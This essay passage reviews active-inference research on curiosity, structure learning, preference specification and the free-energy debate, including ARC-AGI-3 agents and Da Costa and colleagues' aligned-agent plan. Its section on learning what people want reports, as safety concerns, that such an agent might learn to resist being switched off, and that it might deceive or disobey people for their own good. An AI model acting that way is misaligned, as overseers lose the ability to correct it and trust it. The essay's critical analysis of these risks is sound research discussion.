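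Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without having been told it. Such training can't have given the models the answers to private games, but training on thousands of similar games could give a network a suitable prior, just as training on many coins does.

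### Whether a model can learn to be curious

In the paper on the three-ball game, Friston and colleagues argue that "one cannot learn to be curious". How much an agent can learn from a move depends on what it already believes, and its beliefs change as it learns. The agent may therefore need to respond to the same observation with different moves at different times. They conclude that there is no fixed rule an agent could learn for choosing curious actions from observations, though they accept that it can learn information-seeking habits, such as watching the evening news.

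The argument is correct for an agent that responds only to what it sees at the moment. In the maze with the cue, an agent at the starting point should go to the cue if it hasn't seen it yet, and to the food if it has. But an agent with a memory can respond to everything it has seen. Its prior and its history together determine its beliefs, and its beliefs determine how much it would learn from each move. So a fixed rule maps histories to curious actions, and a network can learn to approximate it. Friston and colleagues also deny that an agent could learn to compute expected free energy from its beliefs, because they say that relationship changes with learning too. But their own agent uses the same formula on every move, and only its beliefs change.

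Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had trained a network to seek information ten years earlier, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). In one of their games, one of ten levers paid much more than the rest. An eleventh paid less than any of them, but the player could tell from the amount which lever was the good one. Suppose the good lever pays 5, the other nine pay 1, the eleventh pays about 0.5, and the player has five pulls. Trying the ten levers in turn until one pays 5 earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh lever once and then the good one four times earns about 20.5.

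The network's only reward was the payouts, with nothing extra for gaining information. It trained on many such games, and the good lever varied from game to game. The researchers then froze its connections, and it still pulled the eleventh lever once and then kept to the good one, so it had learned during training when to seek information and when to stop.

This network used information as a means to reward, as AIXI does. But it did learn to choose informative actions, and Friston and colleagues' argument is about whether an agent can learn that. Their conclusion is more plausible for unfamiliar kinds of uncertainty. If the eleventh lever stopped being informative, the trained network would probably still pull it, whereas an agent that calculates information gain from an accurate model would not.

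Language models in ARC-AGI-3 seem less limited to one kind of uncertainty, since the private games have different mechanics from the public ones. Frieder's agent has no learned exploration policy of its own. It relies on its language model's existing abilities and on a hypothesis-testing procedure that its designer set up. Little is known about how OpenAI trained Astra to explore. OpenAI could have rewarded informative moves directly, but Astra would still have learned to seek information through training.

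### Passive training and models that act

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Generating meaning* that living things learn their models by controlling what happens to their bodies, so the models have to capture what actions cause. A child who pushes a cup finds out whether it slides or tips over. A generative AI system trained to predict text or images only observes the results of other people's actions and can't intervene to test what it has learned. Pezzulo and colleagues consider such testing essential for genuine understanding.

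An observer can mistake correlation for causation. Suppose a model reads many records of a game in which good players press a key whenever a door is about to open by itself. The records alone can't show whether the key opens the door. A player can find out by not pressing the key one time and seeing whether the door still opens.

The models in ARC-AGI-3 can run such tests, and the best ones do. Astra predicted what would happen in the guarded maze, acted, and revised its programs when the predictions failed, so Pezzulo and colleagues' description no longer fits these systems. Many current models also practise by acting during training. For example, Frieder used reinforcement learning for one of the versions entered in the competition.

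Acting during training may still be part of the reason the newer models succeed, and nobody has published a comparison between Astra and an otherwise identical model that never acted in training. But the order in which a system learns seems to matter less than Pezzulo and colleagues suggest. An infant acts on things for about a year before it speaks. These models learn from a vast amount of text before they act at all, and they can still use what they learned from it to control an unfamiliar game.

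What the models learn in a game also has less lasting effect than what a child learns from a cup, because it stays in their notes and context and doesn't change their weights. The models also don't need to win to survive. Pezzulo and colleagues think that an organism's need to stay alive gives its internal model meaning, and a puzzle score couldn't settle whether they are right.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of purely neural approaches, welcomes Astra's symbolic models but asks how robust they are. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Doing well in them doesn't show that a model can track a world that changes at random, or decide which of a thousand objects in a workshop matter.

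### A fair comparison with people

The human baseline comes only from people who finished a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so an AI score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance on this measure.

The comparison also favours the models in some ways. ARC Prize paid people for their time, plus $5 for each game they completed, so players had no financial reason to save moves. Trying three keys to see what they do takes a person a second or two, but may make them look inefficient next to a model that thinks at length before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

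People and large pretrained models differ most in how much language they have encountered before the test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as much.

Words are only part of a child's experience. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, several times the text used to train a large model in 2024. Much of that visual data is repetitive, but it includes a great deal about how objects move and what happens when one touches them. Evolution also shaped the child's brain. People and models both learn a game from few moves because they already have a suitable prior, so it is misleading to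 compare the few dozen moves a person needs with the trillions of words used to train a model. People acquire their prior with far less language and far more chances to touch things and see what happens.

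## A proposed general agent that learns its own model structure

People and large pretrained models already have priors when they encounter an unfamiliar game, but the designer of an explicit Bayesian agent has to decide where its priors will come from. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2025) proposes a general agent that would learn the structure of its own model, including a model of what people want. The paper is a research plan, and the parts of the agent that already exist are in separate systems.

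### Inferring structure

The agent would infer states, parameters and structure at different speeds. In a game of pool, it would use each observation to infer where the balls are, a small batch of observations to estimate how quickly they slow down, and a larger batch to decide whether its model needs friction at all, because telling two structures apart takes more data. It would simplify its model by Bayesian model reduction even less often. It would then use the model to score plans by their expected free energy.

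The main difficulty is the number of possible structures. Five variables can be causally linked without loops in 29,281 ways, and ten variables in about 4 × 10^18 ways. Da Costa and colleagues want to narrow the search with *core knowledge*, the basic expectations that infants and many animals seem to be born with. They list at least seven kinds, including knowledge of objects, places, agents and numbers.

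Da Costa and colleagues also want models that convey the same information to divide a single prior probability among them. A model with three hidden causes has six copies that differ only in how the causes are labelled, and a model with ten has 3.6 million. If every copy gets the same weight, the prior has an unintended bias towards models with many hidden causes. The three-ball agent had a small version of this problem, with three copies of "always copy the left ball". They would also like similar models to have similar priors, but the usual measures of distance between two models are infinite when the models contain different variables.

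The agent would build its models from two kinds of module, one for discrete states and one for continuous motion. Modeling a pool ball takes both, because the ball rolls in a nearly straight line until it reaches a cushion, where a discrete state switches it to a new line. EMPA's hypotheses were programs in much the same language as the games it played, but Da Costa and colleagues point out that a designer usually doesn't know what process generates the data. They hope that stacks of these modules can describe most natural environments, but expect the current set to be too limited for many purposes.

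Da Costa and colleagues don't settle on a search method either. The agent could keep a few candidate structures and revise them, or train a neural network to propose structures in proportion to their probability. AXIOM and EMPA show that programs can learn the structure of simple games. To learn what people want, the agent would also need to represent other agents whose models differ from its own. Da Costa and colleagues say agents that can do this have yet to be developed.

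### Built in, learned or fixed

A designer can build in each prior as an expectation that evidence can overturn, fix it so that no experience can change it, or leave the agent to learn it. For example, Da Costa and colleagues suggest including in core knowledge the prior that objects can't affect one another at a distance but agents can, so if two things seem to interact at a distance, at least one must be an agent.

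Now suppose the agent sees a magnet pull a nail. Either the magnet is an object that acts at a distance, or it is an agent that wants the nail. If such an object would pull every time and an agent only half the time, each pull favours the first explanation by 2 to 1.

| Designer's choice | Prior that the magnet is an object | After 5 pulls | After 20 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to be learned | 50% | 97% | over 99.99% |
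| Build it in, open to revision | 0.1% | 3% | 99.9% |
| Fix it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The built-in expectation delays the discovery by a few observations, which is acceptable if the expectation is right about nearly everything else the agent meets. With a fixed expectation, the agent would never stop treating the magnet as another agent. Da Costa and colleagues write that the agent could infer this "with certainty", which would require the fixed version. But they also cite work by Pouncy and Gershman in which core knowledge was only a soft constraint and still made a game-playing program learn in a more humanlike way.

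Learning a prior from too little data is risky. Model reduction can choose whichever prior makes the data most probable, and after a single coin toss that lands heads, that is a prior that the coin has two heads. An agent that adopted it would rule out tails permanently. Da Costa and colleagues therefore advise using the method only after enough data has come in.

Preferences involve the same choice. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, describe the preference for not being eaten as precise, and a preference for coffee over tea as much less so. With infinite precision, the agent would give every outcome except the preferred one a probability of zero. Any plan that might lead to one of those other outcomes would then have an infinitely bad score, and if every plan carried that risk, the agent couldn't choose between them.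 So a designer would normally keep the precision finite.

But a preference's strength is separate from whether experience can change it. A designer can give an agent a mild preference for coffee that never changes, or let it learn a very strong one.

### Hard and soft goals in a small maze

The strength of an agent's preferences affects what it will explore. Suppose an agent knows a route that certainly leads to its goal, and notices a passage that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to the square beside it. Trying the passage would provide ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. If the agent's preferences make the goal r times as probable as the neighbouring square, the risk of ending up there carries a penalty of ½ ln r. The agent tries the passage only if this penalty is smaller than the information gained, which requires r to be below 4. It would therefore try the passage with a soft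 preference of 2 to 1, where the penalty is 0.35, but keep to the known route with a hard preference of 98 to 1, where the penalty is 2.29.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested hard and soft preferences in a three-by-three grid. Their agents started in one corner and had four moves to reach the opposite corner, without knowing at first what each move did. Only six of the 256 possible plans succeed. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, a separate preferred square for each step along a route.

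Goal shaping mattered more than hardness. All ten agents with hard goals and shaping succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward, but they kept to a single route. Agents without shaping made more mistakes but found all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked, though the researchers didn't test this. Hardness made little difference among the agents without shaping, which were at the goal 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard goals. These percentages seem to be shares of all steps, in which case the maximum was 20%.

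The unshaped agents also had trouble with the score's risk term, which after every move compares where a plan is expected to lead with where the agent wants to be. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. A known route that passes through three other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads and gives all nine squares equal probability after each move, that plan's risk is only 4 × 1.91, or 7.6. On risk alone, the untried plan therefore scores better than the one the agent knows will succeed. Setting a separate hard goal for each step lowers the known route's risk to 0.3, so it scores better than the untried plan.

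Torresan and colleagues saw this happen in a maze. Rarely tried plans that fail became more probable than plans that work, and success dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. The risk term in expected free energy sometimes steered agents toward plans whose outcomes they couldn't predict. This weakens one of the safety arguments for the general agent, Da Costa and colleagues' claim that expected free energy makes agents cautious because the risk term steers them away from outcomes they don't want.

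### Whether preferences replace reward design

Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that active inference could free developers from designing rewards by hand. AI systems that learn from their own experience still need someone to turn each goal into a reward and add a penalty for each harmful way of reaching it. Wen proposes an agent that uses a large language model as its world model and chooses actions by minimizing expected free energy.

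In Wen's example, an agent working as a laboratory assistant is preparing an enzyme test when an indicator unexpectedly turns yellow, a sign of acid. The agent considers adding a strong base at once, asking a person, starting again, or measuring the acidity and then correcting it carefully. It measures first, because that provides information and avoids a spill. The example uses invented scores, and Wen didn't run an experiment.

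The information term saves some work here, since it makes a separate reward for measuring unnecessary. But someone still had to write the five weighted preferences listed in an appendix. For instance, keeping corrosive chemicals off the bench and the researcher has a weight of 0.95, and finishing within 30 minutes has 0.85. The agent avoids spills because its designer thought of them, and the list has no preference about toxic fumes.

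The designer would have to choose the weights as carefully as rewards. Suppose each weight is the probability of satisfying that condition under the agent's preferences. The penalty for a spill is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats, and the penalty for finishing late is 1.7. To avoid being late, the agent would accept up to a 59% chance of spilling something corrosive. If the designer raised the first weight to 0.9999, the agent would still accept up to a 19% chance. At a weight of exactly 1, it would reject every plan with any chance of a spill and might never pick up the bottle.

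Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences is effectively the same as designing a reward function, and that goal shaping corresponds to the extra rewards developers give for intermediate steps. The natural logarithm of a preference can serve as a reward, so an agent that prefers food to other outcomes by 20 to 1 gets about 3 more units of reward for food. Active inference can remove the need for a separate exploration bonus, but the designer still has to decide which outcomes the agent should prefer and how strongly.

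### Learning what people want

Da Costa and colleagues hope that the agent could infer much of this from people. In their version of active inference, a person's model of the world includes their preferences, so an agent that learned the model would also learn what to aim for. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability of their experience under their own model, and harm as the negative of well-being. By this definition, an experience with a probability of 10% does 2.3 nats of harm, and one with a probability of 1% does 4.6.

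They illustrate this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. Their robot's only preference is that people come to little harm. They expect it to learn Asimov's other two laws by itself. Disobedience surprises people, so the robot would learn to obey, and it can't prevent harm unless it exists, so it would learn to protect itself. Learning to protect itself raises a safety concern, because a robot that expected people to suffer without it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

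The definition of harm also works only if people's models describe what they want, and the models may describe only what they expect. Someone with chronic pain might give a painful morning a probability of 95%. By the formula, a painful morning does 0.05 nats of harm and a painless one does 3.0, so a robot that cured the pain would count as doing harm. Storing preferences separately from beliefs, as Junker and colleagues recommended, avoids this, but the robot then has to infer both from what people do. A person who walks past a café may dislike coffee or may not know the café is there. Da Costa and colleagues expect their agent to ask questions in such cases, because it would be curious about people for the same reason it is curious about everything else.

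They also acknowledge that an agent that understands people well could manipulate them. Even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good, or disobey an order because it judged that they would be better off. They would therefore limit its power to intervene until it understands people's interests better than any human does. They leave open how it should weigh one person's well-being against another's, which they call an ethical question for society. So people would still have to specify some of the most important preferences.

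### Preferences after a change of model

Supporters also argue that explicit models are easier to check. Friston and colleagues contrast systems that represent their own uncertainty with black boxes, whose users can't know how confident the system is. An engineer could read a table of preferences before switching an agent on, and could see which belief led to a bad decision. This is a real advantage for a small model, but a lesser one in Wen's design, where the preferences are English sentences but the meaning of "spill" is somewhere in the weights of a language model.

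It also shrinks if the agent can restructure its model. Suppose a warehouse robot has separate states for bumping into a person and bumping into a mannequin, and its preferences give them probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.1. So far, both have stood still and stopped the robot in the same way. A model that merges the two states is simpler and predicts everything equally well, so model reduction would favour it. If the preferences are added together, as priors are when two values merge, the combined state has a probability of 0.1001. The penalty for bumping into a person then falls from 9.2 nats to 2.3, although the robot has observed nothing relevant to how much people matter.

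AI safety researchers call this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. A designer could forbid the robot to merge or remove the category "person", but this would freeze part of the model's structure. If the category covered only upright people, the robot could never correct it. The designer could instead specify preferences about raw observations, which would still apply after any change in hidden states, but no list of camera images can define "person".

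Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's estimate of people's well-being depends on how finely it represents them. They reply that maximising model evidence will find the right level of detail. The warehouse robot is a counterexample, because maximising evidence selects the distinctions that help prediction, which may not be the ones people care about. Their plan has no rule for carrying a preference over from an old model to a new one.

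### Byrnes and Leventov on the free-energy principle

Another dispute is whether the theory behind the proposal helps anyone build or understand such an agent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that it doesn't. He accepts that the cortex probably does something like Bayesian inference on its sensory input, but he objects to the free-energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that because the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, it applies equally to bacteria and people, so it can't imply anything specific about how either works.

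Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat. One can describe it as predicting a constant temperature and acting to make the prediction true. But it is much easier to work out what happens when the thermostat sticks, or when two thermostats control one heater, by thinking of it as an ordinary feedback system. The description also hides the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which actually makes predictions. And it treats two problems that need different algorithms as one, since we can observe the right answer after a prediction fails but not which action would have worked after an action fails.

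Roman Leventov replied in the comments that Byrnes had conflated the free-energy principle with active inference, which adds the assumptions that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions by expected free energy. Leventov values the principle as a general vocabulary for goals and agency, which could be useful because nobody knew what design the first general AI would have. Perception and action may use separate algorithms, but they work as one system, and someone has to predict what the whole system will do. Leventov also conceded that the literature glosses over the step from the principle to active inference, and that a detailed description of a particular system is more precise when one is available.

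Byrnes has the stronger argument about how to build an agent. Every part of Da Costa and colleagues' plan, from core knowledge to model reduction, makes sense as Bayesian statistics, and EMPA is a comparable system built without the free-energy principle. AXIOM shows that active inference can also produce a working program, although curiosity added little to its scores. Leventov's case for a shared vocabulary is harder to judge. It would be stronger with an example of a prediction about a real AI system that researchers had missed without that vocabulary.

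Byrnes also thinks that a good design should keep beliefs and desires separate and update them differently, to prevent wishful thinking. Active-inference models with a separate preference table already do much of this. Another commenter suggested using such a table to make AI safer. Developers would record people's actions and the outcomes, train an agent to reproduce both, and then shift its preferences slightly toward better outcomes while keeping its actions typical of people. Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that the data could support it, because many important actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and an AI that invents something new will produce outcomes that no record of human behaviour contains.
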